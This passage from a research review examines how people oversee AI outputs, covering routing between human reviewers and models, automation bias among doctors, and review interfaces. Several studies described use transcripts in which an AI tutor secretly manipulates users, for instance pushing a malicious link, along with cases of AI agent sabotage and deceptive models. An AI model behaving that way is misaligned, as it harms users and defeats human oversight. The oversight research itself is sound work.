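That comparison overstates the benefit of the evidence, because anyone from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, reviewers who had practised on this and similar tasks scored 82.7% on the whole set when working individually and unaided, up from 75.1%. Routing with their majority votes reached 90.3%, and adding search results and quotations made no real difference (90.5%). Practice therefore seems to account for at least half of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3%, and perhaps most of it.

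Practised reviewers did worse with the fullest version of the AI's help. On the uncertain sentences, individuals scored 74.1% alone and 70.0% when they saw the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The AI was the same as in earlier rounds and still about 60% accurate on these sentences, but the reviewers had improved, so deferring to it lowered their accuracy more than before.

Routing still worked because the practised reviewers remained much better than the AI on sentences where the AI's confidence was low. But an organisation that tests its review screen on beginners could choose a design that makes its experienced staff worse at reviewing.

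### Does it work on other tasks?

Checking single sentences on the web suits ordinary people fairly well. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on nine collections of questions, ranging from graduate science to logic puzzles and long stories. Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study, directed this one too. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and 420 people from Prolific supplied the unaided human answers. The researchers dropped one collection from the routing test because the AI got 98.3% of it right. They set the thresholds on part of the data and tested them on the remaining 952 questions:

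| Collection | Questions | People (majority) | AI | Combined by routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that need a web search | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Comprehension of long stories | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Transcripts: manipulation by a tutor | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
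| Transcripts: sabotage by an AI agent | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Transcripts: lies about facts | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The overall gain of 0.4 points comes from four questions, three of them in the collection most like DeepMind's fact-checking task. The improvement on that collection is about as large as the one Jain and colleagues found with unaided reviewers, but three questions are far too few to confirm it.

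Xu and colleagues estimate that a study of this size had a 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of reporting a gain where there is none, so this study could hardly distinguish a small benefit from none. Xu and colleagues had chosen the sample size assuming that routing would help as much as it had at DeepMind.

People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even someone who chose perfectly between the two answers would have scored about 78%.

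These results are better evidence about answering hard questions than about detecting errors. Except in the transcript tasks, participants had to answer the questions themselves rather than check an existing answer. Someone who can't solve a chemistry problem might still notice a contradiction in a written solution. The participants were also laypeople, and chemists would presumably have done better on chemistry. Those counted as "people alone" could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively. That help may have made their errors more like GPT-5-mini's.

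The transcript tasks are closer to error checking, because participants judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. People and the reviewing AI tended to notice different things. When an AI tutor was secretly trying to manipulate the user, people caught attempts to extract a researcher's email address, while the reviewing AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links.

Xu and colleagues also tested AI help on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Seeing its two most likely answers raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People followed wrong suggestions 61% of the time, but their accuracy on those questions didn't fall, so on average the help did not cause over-reliance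 as defined earlier.

Another version split each question into smaller ones and asked people only about the parts where the AI was unsure. This helped with questions that chained several facts together, since people could look up each fact separately, but it failed on all 17 transcripts in the test. In one, a tutor was trying to get the user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI broke the conversation into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so reviewers had no chance to correct the error.

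### A larger test with more equal partners

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in a team again led by Jain, tested the idea in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* on collections of questions where current models score below 70%, so that people would have more to contribute. They gathered 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including questions about false claims, biased answers, deceptive models and unsafe plans.

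Committees of three people scored 62.5% and Anthropic's Sonnet scored 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong, so choosing perfectly between them would have scored 78.0%. But routing each question to one or the other captured almost none of this gain. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and partners, routing scored an average of 0.3 points below the better partner alone, even though the researchers used the routing rule that did best on the test questions in each case.

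Seeing Sonnet's answers also made people less useful as a check on it. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, committees scored 36.7% alone but only 20.6% after seeing three of its candidate answers. On the questions it got right, they improved by 7.3 points. Committees therefore corrected Sonnet about 220 fewer times and repeated its correct answers about 190 more times. Overall accuracy barely changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%, but a developer who already has Sonnet's answers benefits only from the corrections.

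One part of the study comes close to measuring error detection directly. When people judged detailed plans for unsafe actions, they recognised 89.7% of the unsafe actions alone, 81.2% with Sonnet's three candidate answers, and 84.9% with a version that split the task into parts and used Gemini to fill in most of them. With help, people also accepted more of the safe plans, so it reduced both detection and false alarms.

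Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the changes. The assistants were also at a disadvantage on some of the factual questions because they couldn't search the web, while the comparison models could. On one set of factual questions, people's accuracy fell by 26.3 points when they saw the candidate answers, which may be partly because the suggestions were poor.

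### Checking court files with an AI assistant

The results are more encouraging in a study where reviewers had to find evidence in long documents. A court can rule by default against a defendant who doesn't respond to a lawsuit, but someone should still check that the paperwork is in order. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each debt-collection case, although the files average 55 pages. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, all of which the court had approved, researchers found six with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment.

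In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and tested it with 66 law students. After training, each student had up to ten minutes per case to decide whether it met seven legal requirements. The assistant gave a verdict on each requirement, a short explanation, and quotations with links to the highlighted passages in the original files. The analysis covers 204 case reviews with the assistant and 204 without it.

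| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and lawsuit filed in time | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
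| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

Averaged over the seven requirements, students were about 88% accurate alone and 94% accurate with the assistant, which was about 93% accurate by itself. Students were also 25.9% faster with it. The advantage over unaided students is well established, but the one-point advantage over the assistant alone is not statistically significant. The study therefore suggests, but does not demonstrate, that students and the assistant are more accurate together than either is alone.

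Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms, in which students rejected paperwork that was in order. These fell from roughly 140 to 75 with the assistant. The published detection rates imply that students found 67 of 89 defects (75%) alone and 75 (84%) with the assistant. The extra detections came mainly from one requirement, that the amount requested match the complaint, where students found 11 of 18 defects alone and 17 with help. For the debtor's address, they found 13 of 19 alone and 12 with help.

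The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, even though they saw its verdict and explanation. They relied on it too much in a few cases, following wrong recommendations where students without the assistant had judged correctly. But they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its mistakes.

The citations probably explain much of this, although Worledge and colleagues reported no comparison with an assistant that lacked them. Finding a payment date in 55 pages is slow, but checking a highlighted date takes seconds. Accuracy improved most on requirements that involve this kind of search. DeepMind's reviewers also had quotations, but they still had to decide whether a few sentences from a website were enough evidence. The assistant was also right more than nine times out of ten, whereas the fact-checker was right on only about 60% of the sentences it sent to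 people. By the earlier calculation, showing a verdict as reliable as the assistant's should do much less damage.

The students were new to this kind of case, and an experienced court attorney might gain less from the assistant, as the experienced fact-checkers did. But the students also had a checklist and more than twice the time that court staff spend on a case. Unaided staff may therefore miss more than the unaided students did, in which case the assistant could help them more.

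### When is it worth adding a person?

Combining two checkers can only help if they make different errors. People have an advantage over a second model because their errors overlap less with the first model's. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly checkers' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60, while people paired with either model scored about 0.41. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the study of Nature-family papers, also found that AI reviewers repeated each other's points far more than human reviewers did.

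AI models still differ enough that combining them helps. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), several models together found 83.3% of the errors planted in scientific papers, while the best single model found 71.6%. People wrote 39% of the comments in the study but a larger share of those about broad, abstract concerns, while the AI systems contributed more of the technical points. Pooling comments this way finds more errors, and nobody has to choose between two verdicts, though someone still has to weed out the false alarms.

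A large difference in errors can be misleading, however, because some of it is luck. Suppose an AI answers 65.3% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a coin flip provides the second opinion. The coin would be right on half of the AI's errors on average, so always picking the right answer when either had it would score 82.7%, which is higher than the 78.0% possible with real people in Shi and colleagues' study. But we would have no way to know when to trust the coin. Many of the study's questions had more than two options, so guessing would succeed less often, but people must still have guessed some of the 12.7% that only they got right, and no routing rule could exploit those lucky guesses.

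Routing also needs a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones. One way to measure this is how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 50% being chance. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 73% and Gemini's scored 68%. For GPT-5-mini on the transcripts of deceptive assistants, every method that Xu and colleagues tried gave about 50%. These were some of the tasks where people had the most to add, but no confidence threshold could separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones, because it was as confident when it missed the deception as when it caught it.

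Even an informative confidence score isn't enough if people find the same questions hard. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, its accuracy was 37.7%, compared with its usual 68.9%. The human majority's accuracy also fell on these questions, from 49.9% to 35.2%, slightly below the AI's. The score had correctly identified hard questions, but sending all of them to laypeople would not have helped. At DeepMind, people kept most of their accuracy on the sentences that were hard for the AI, perhaps because they could search the web and judge the sources.

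Whether a real improvement is worth paying for depends on the cost of an error. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) sets the threshold for human review in content moderation by weighing the cost of an undetected error, estimated from the customers a business would lose, against the cost of a review. If people are right with probability *h* on an item and the AI with probability *s*, a review is worthwhile when

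$$(h - s) \times \text{cost of an error} > \text{cost of the review}$$

Unaided majority votes were 10.8 points better on DeepMind's uncertain sentences. Having five or six people rate a sentence was therefore worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong label was worth more than about nine times the price of the ratings. That may well be the case for medical advice, but probably not for a remark about algae.

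Uncertain cases can go to a stronger model instead of a person. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, used a cheap model to compare pairs of answers and passed its uncertain cases to a slower model that reasons before deciding. On 1,610 new pairs, this was 0.9 points more accurate than using GPT-6 for everything, at 41% of the cost. A person who reviews uncertain cases therefore has to do better than a stronger model, not just the model that was unsure. The cheap model's confidence was less reliable when the answers' style was designed to mislead.

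## Why do reviewers accept wrong answers that an AI supports?

When an AI was wrong, fact-checkers at Google DeepMind who saw its reasoning and verdict did worse than people who saw nothing from it. Medical researchers usually call this kind of over-reliance *automation bias*, which means accepting an automated recommendation and disregarding information that contradicts it.

Wrong AI suggestions can make reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they thought came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly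 when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product might be wrong much less than 30% of the time, so these figures don't show how many mammograms doctors would misread in practice.

### What happens when the AI's verdict comes first

A doctor who sees an AI's diagnosis first can check whether it fits the symptoms instead of having to come up with one, as a doctor working alone would. This is easier but can be misleading. For example, vomiting fits the stomach virus suggested in one of the drafted patient messages, but it also fits the ketoacidosis that most of the physicians missed.

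An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag an error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which clinicians follow wrong advice despite having contrary information, from omission errors, in which they fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them. For example, if a critic comments on three lines of a program, a reviewer may check those lines and skim the rest.

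Agreeing is also much cheaper than checking. Let *q* be the probability that the AI is wrong, *d* the probability that a check finds the error, *L* the loss if nobody finds it and *C* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

$$q \times d \times L > C$$

Suppose that an undetected error wastes an hour and a check finds half of all errors. A check is then worth at most three minutes if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and at most 36 seconds if it is wrong 2% of the time. So a reviewer who checks less as the AI improves is not necessarily lazy or gullible. But the loss often falls on someone else, such as a patient, and a reviewer who considers only their own time will check too little.

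Reviewers also have to guess *q*, mostly from the errors they have noticed. Someone who rarely checks will notice few errors, conclude that the AI is reliable, and check even less. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram experiment may have had a similar effect.

The effort needed to check an answer seems to matter in practice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify. This fits the default-judgment study, where highlighted passages made checking quick.

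### Does training protect doctors?

One possible remedy is to teach people that AI makes mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

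Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional reference works. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations on three of the cases, while the other 22 got the unaltered recommendations. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the trial, describes the planted errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

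Under the plan in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the main score gave physicians points for up to three plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each, sensible next steps, and the final diagnosis. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
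|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These scores average over all six cases, so they understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the planted errors made no difference on the three cases with sound advice, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points corresponds to about 23 points on each case with faulty advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read a faulty recommendation was presumably larger still.

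However, the trial doesn't strictly show over-reliance, because the comparison group received good AI advice rather than none. Suppose physicians would score 85% on a case with sound advice and 62% with faulty advice. If they would have scored 75% alone, the faulty advice lowered their score by 13 points, and the other 10 points are the benefit they would have gained from sound advice. If they would have scored 62% alone, the faulty advice did no harm. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the difference came from the faulty advice.

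I think the wrong advice itself probably caused some of the loss. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below its level without advice. Qazi and colleagues gave the training to everyone, so their trial can't show whether it helped. It does show that bad advice could still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training.

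People may not notice that an AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses for a case, consult a chatbot, and rank them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy hadn't changed, so they could tell that it had affected them, but they didn't seem able to tell whether it had helped or hurt.

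Some evidence suggests that doctors are less easily led in everyday work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who did and did not have help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The doctors evidently didn't adopt the chatbot's conclusions wholesale. But the comparison detects systematic changes, so it could easily miss a doctor who occasionally accepted a wrong suggestion.

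### Warning doctors about doubtful advice

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a remedy on 72 physicians with AI training. All of them saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a confidence rating and a coloured signal for each recommendation.

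The ratings came from three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the signal is red if the models' average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if the average is 100%, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would produce a red signal because they average 85%.

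Physicians given the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings therefore helped on balance, but this score averages over faulty and sound advice, so it doesn't show whether they also caused some under-reliance by putting physicians off good advice. A gain of 15.2 points on the faulty cases and no change on the others would produce this average, but so would a gain of 20 points on the faulty cases and a loss of about 5 on the others.

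The physicians' trial also doesn't separate the effect of stating the AI's overall accuracy from that of the case-by-case signal. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a study of 272 people in which showing how an AI had performed on similar past cases improved decisions, especially when the AI was wrong but confident, while stating its overall accuracy didn't. This suggests that the case-by-case signal also accounted for most of the effect in the physicians' trial.

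I'm less sure the signal would work as well on natural errors. The researchers altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it hadn't made. It might have rated its own mistakes more highly, and the other two models might have made some of the same ones.

### Do explanations help doctors reject wrong diagnoses?

If an AI gives its reasons, a reviewer could in principle find the faulty step. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The researchers kept the errors that GPT-4 had made on its own.

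| Format of the advice | AI's own accuracy | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points |
| List of five diagnoses with short justifications | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

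The ranges cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong. For the list, the table counts only the first diagnosis. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that showing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. Showing the reasoning did this much better than showing the list, but no better than giving the diagnosis alone. Judging by the group sizes and percentages, radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed 34 of 120 wrong ones (28%), while those who also saw reasoning followed 28 of 92 (30%).

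The reasoning group did better overall partly because its advice was better. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy by five points, and radiologists in this group also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in all three formats, the reasoning group no longer had a significant advantage. But that comparison leaves out many cases where the format could matter, and the reasoning group still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes.

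The radiologists don't seem to have relied much on the content of the reasoning. They followed a correct diagnosis 90.8% of the time when the reasoning behind it was right and 94.0% when the reasoning was wrong. If they had checked each step, I'd expect bad reasoning to have made them more doubtful.

The list of five diagnoses did worst at preventing over-reliance, even though doctors are taught to consider several. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that the list looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of other diagnoses. But in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list, so omissions can't fully explain the over-reliance.

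The researchers counted a radiologist as following the AI whenever their diagnoses matched, but some radiologists would have made the same mistake alone. The cases with wrong diagnoses also differed between formats. Still, the results fit Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026). This summary of a review of 45 studies reports that explanations can increase clinicians' trust, including their trust in wrong recommendations.

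### Noticing an error without acting on it

A reviewer can approve a wrong answer because they didn't notice the error, or because they noticed it and let it pass. Better evidence may help a reviewer who didn't notice, but it won't help one who has doubts and lacks the time, authority or confidence to act on them. Most experiments, including the one with patient messages, record only the final decision, so they can't distinguish the two cases.

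Acting on a doubt can also be risky. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who is only 60% sure that the AI is wrong might reasonably worry about how overruling it would look in court.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured reviewers' doubts about an AI's scores separately from their decisions to change their ratings. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were usable.

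The experts often noticed the planted errors. Their average agreement was 2.73 out of 5 for these errors and 3.85 for scores that were about right. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, they objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the sound scores. They caught larger errors more often, with 55% caught when the score was off by four points and 29% when it was off by two.

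But the experts revised their own ratings only 21% of the time after seeing a planted error, and 17% of the time after seeing a sound score. Dong and colleagues describe this as recognising problems without necessarily acting on them. I don't think this shows a failure to act, because the experts had already given their own ratings, and keeping those is often the right response to a wrong AI score.

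The experts failed to object to 56% of the planted errors, but they usually didn't adopt those errors either. Committing to a rating before they saw the AI's score may have protected them even from errors they didn't notice. If they had seen the score first, as most chatbot users do, some of those errors might have ended up in their ratings. Dong and colleagues didn't test this, and they had no group that rated the videos twice without AI.

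### When is it rational to defer?

If the AI is usually right, a person who always follows it may make fewer mistakes than one who tries to catch its errors. Accepting those errors may therefore not always be a failure, as I have treated it so far. Penn LDI's *In the Loop or On the Loop* reports a speech by Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a Harvard-affiliated center, on how much authority doctors may have to give up to systems more accurate than they are.

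Suppose the AI gives yes-or-no verdicts and is right with probability *a*. A reviewer objects to a share *d* of its wrong verdicts and a share *f* of its right ones, and reverses every verdict they object to. By the same arithmetic that made it hard for GPT-4 to improve its own answers, always deferring is more accurate when

$$\frac{a}{1-a} > \frac{d}{f}$$

With the EduPanel experts' rates of 44% and 10%, *d*/*f* is 4.4, and deferring wins once the AI is right more than about 81% of the time. Here is what would happen to 1,000 verdicts if those rates applied:

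| AI's accuracy | Errors if the reviewer always defers | AI's errors left after review | New errors from wrong objections | Total errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 168 | 70 | 238 |
| 90% | 100 | 56 | 90 | 146 |
| 98% | 20 | 11 | 98 | 109 |

At 90% accuracy, deferring to the AI gives 46 fewer errors than reviewing. But it lets through all 100 of the AI's errors, including the 44 that the reviewer would have caught. Deferring therefore makes sense only for someone who cares more about average accuracy than about catching the AI's errors.

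The medical students' results show a similar trade-off. More than twice as many students improved as got worse after consulting the chatbot, so it was reasonable for them to use it, even though 26 got worse.

The argument for deferring is weaker when a missed error does more harm than a wrong objection. In the example with 90% accuracy, the review prevents 44 errors and causes 90, so it is still worthwhile if a missed error is more than about twice as harmful. A missed blood clot is plausibly much more than twice as bad as an unnecessary scan. But with a 98% accurate AI, a missed error would have to be about 11 times as harmful to justify the review.

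Reviewers who doubt a verdict can also look something up, order a test or ask a colleague before deciding whether to reverse it. If that always settled the matter correctly, the reviewer would investigate 134 objections, correct 44 errors and cause none. False alarms would then take time but wouldn't reduce accuracy. So deferring to a good AI is most reasonable when there is no practical way to resolve a doubt, and hard to justify when a discrepancy would take a minute to check.

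An organisation should also be wary of a reviewer who defers to the AI, even when deferring is rational. If the reviewer always accepts the AI's verdict, the organisation pays for a review that can't catch the AI's mistakes, and outsiders may believe that a person has checked the answer. It might do better to drop the review, or save it for cases where people can judge answers better than the AI.

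### The cost of rejecting good advice

Spitzer and colleagues found that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so the radiologists would have scored higher on average by always deferring to it. Those who saw GPT-4's reasoning rejected an average of about 2.8 of its four wrong diagnoses, but also between 1 and 1.5 of its 16 right ones. Since they still scored below GPT-4's 80%, they must have found the correct diagnosis in fewer than 1.5 of the four cases GPT-4 got wrong, which suggests that they found it easier to recognise a wrong diagnosis than to correct it.

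A bad explanation can make this under-reliance worse. Radiologists who saw the list of diagnoses followed a correct first choice 87.7% of the time when its explanation was right, but 75.0% of the time when its explanation was wrong. In these cases, rejecting a diagnosis because of a bad explanation meant giving up a right answer, even though it sounds like careful reviewing.

An early trial with GPT-4 suggests that people can leave a lot of good advice unused. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to the model with physicians who used only conventional resources. Access didn't significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with access didn't necessarily see and reject all the advice that would have helped, because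 their questions may not have elicited some of it.

Whether someone has relied too little on an AI can depend on the reference label. In the EduPanel study, one video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation but the AI caught the error, so ignoring the AI would clearly have been a mistake. For most ratings, it was less clear whether ignoring the AI was a mistake. The AI's scores differed from the final reference labels by 0.55 points on average, while the experts' ratings differed by 0.73 even after they had seen its advice. This gap may not show under-reliance, because the researcher who set the labels had read the AI's comments. The AI's average error was 0.85 when measured against the experts' consensus from before they saw its advice, almost the same as the typical expert's 0.87.

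## Which review interfaces help people find errors?

When reviewers don't have time to check all of a long answer, an interface can help them choose what to check by marking doubtful text. It can also help them find evidence by showing the relevant source. Both features improved people's verdicts in some experiments. But people often liked displays that didn't measurably improve their accuracy, so reviewers may praise an interface that doesn't help them find more errors.

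### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlights can show readers which parts of an answer to check first. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes an early test in which 120 people used a search tool built on GPT-3 to compare pairs of SUVs by their ratio of cargo space to length. On the last of three comparisons, the tool's first reply often contained a wrong measurement to which GPT-3 had assigned a low probability. On that comparison, 26% of the people who saw plain text chose the right car. When red highlights marked measurements with a probability of 50% or less, 53% chose correctly, and when green highlights also marked the more probable ones, 58% did.

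The highlights worked mainly by prompting people to search again. Among people who asked for the whole comparison in one query, 2 of 19 searched again after seeing plain text, compared with 15 of 31 after seeing highlights. But the test suited highlighting, because the wrong measurements were also the ones to which GPT-3 assigned low probabilities. If GPT-3 had assigned a high probability to a common mistake, the red-and-green version would have marked it green.

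Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested highlights from a much better detector. They had GPT-5 write fictional company documents and answers based on them, and planted errors in 63 of the 100 answers. Some errors contradicted the documents, and others were claims the documents didn't support. GPT-5 then labelled every sentence as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and the interface highlighted the contradicted and unsupported ones.

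Twelve people each worked through 20 answers with each of four displays. They had five minutes per answer to complete three multiple-choice questions about the documents, which they could open with a button.

| Display | Quiz questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| One colour for all doubtful sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
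| Separate colours, plus a short explanation of each label | 86.9% |

People did clearly better on the quiz with any of the three highlighted displays than with plain text. The two-colour display cut the share of wrong quiz answers from 21.9% to 12.5%. The differences among the three highlighted displays were small enough to be due to chance. The quiz measures error detection only indirectly, because someone can find the right answer in the documents without noticing that the AI got it wrong, and 37 of the AI's answers contained no planted error.

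After the experiment, participants ranked the displays by usefulness and generally preferred those with more information. They ranked the version with explanations highest, although adding explanations hadn't raised accuracy. They also opened the source documents less often with explanations (about 9 times per 20 answers) than with two colours alone (12 times). Some said the explanations saved effort or served as excerpts of the evidence. The difference in document use could easily be due to chance, but it suggests that explanations might feel useful without improving accuracy because people read the detector's reasons instead of the documents.

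### Comments attached to passages

A comment can name the suspected problem, which a highlight leaves the reader to work out. CriticGPT, for example, attached its comments to quotations from the answer. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate annotation tool for long answers. The tool marks doubtful words, sentences and passages, as well as statements that seem to conflict, and lists them in order of priority. Clicking on one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests a way to check it.

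Eighteen people each reviewed two AI-written texts, as though preparing background material for a teammate. They could make only five checks per text. They used U-Lens for one text and a simpler display for the other, which labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

| Average result | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on statements without errors, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
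| Correct verdicts on the statements checked | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |

U-Lens significantly reduced wasted checks and time, but the difference in correct verdicts could be due to chance. People using U-Lens reached about 3.6 correct verdicts per text on average, and at most 0.13 of those concerned sound statements, so they correctly identified at least 3.5 errors. People using sentence labels reached about 3.1 correct verdicts, so they identified at most 3.1 errors. U-Lens therefore had at least a small advantage on average, but with so few participants, a larger study may not find the same result. Mei and colleagues didn't report how many errors remained in the text that people hadn't checked.

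The experiment also can't show whether attaching comments to passages helps by itself, because U-Lens also added a ranking, explanations and suggested checks. In interviews, 17 of the 18 participants said the cards helped them identify what was at issue in a marked passage. One complained that a low-confidence label alone left the question "what exactly are you questioning?" unanswered. But eight found the cards too long or repetitive.

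### When the detector misses an error

Marking some of the text can make people neglect the rest. One U-Lens user said that if an error appeared in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another said they read the unmarked parts less carefully. But a third, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems the system hadn't marked.

Let *r* be the share of errors that the detector marks, *m* the share of marked errors that the reviewer then catches, and *u* the share of unmarked errors that the reviewer catches. Overall,

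$$\text{detection rate} = r m + (1-r)u$$

Suppose a reviewer catches 50% of errors in plain text but, with highlights, catches 80% of the marked errors and only 20% of the unmarked ones. A detector that marks 90% of the errors raises the reviewer's overall detection rate to 74%. In Shen and colleagues' test, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 rejected 55% of wrong code changes. A detector that marks errors at that rate raises the reviewer's detection rate only to 53%. If the detector marks fewer than half of the errors, the reviewer does better with plain text. Even with a good detector, the reviewer misses 80% of the unmarked errors, compared with 50% in plain text.

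Kamei and colleagues' main experiment couldn't show whether participants would miss errors by skipping unmarked text, because GPT-5 flagged all 104 sentences with planted errors. It also flagged 19 of the 501 sound sentences. Real errors may be harder to detect, especially since GPT-5 had also generated the test material.

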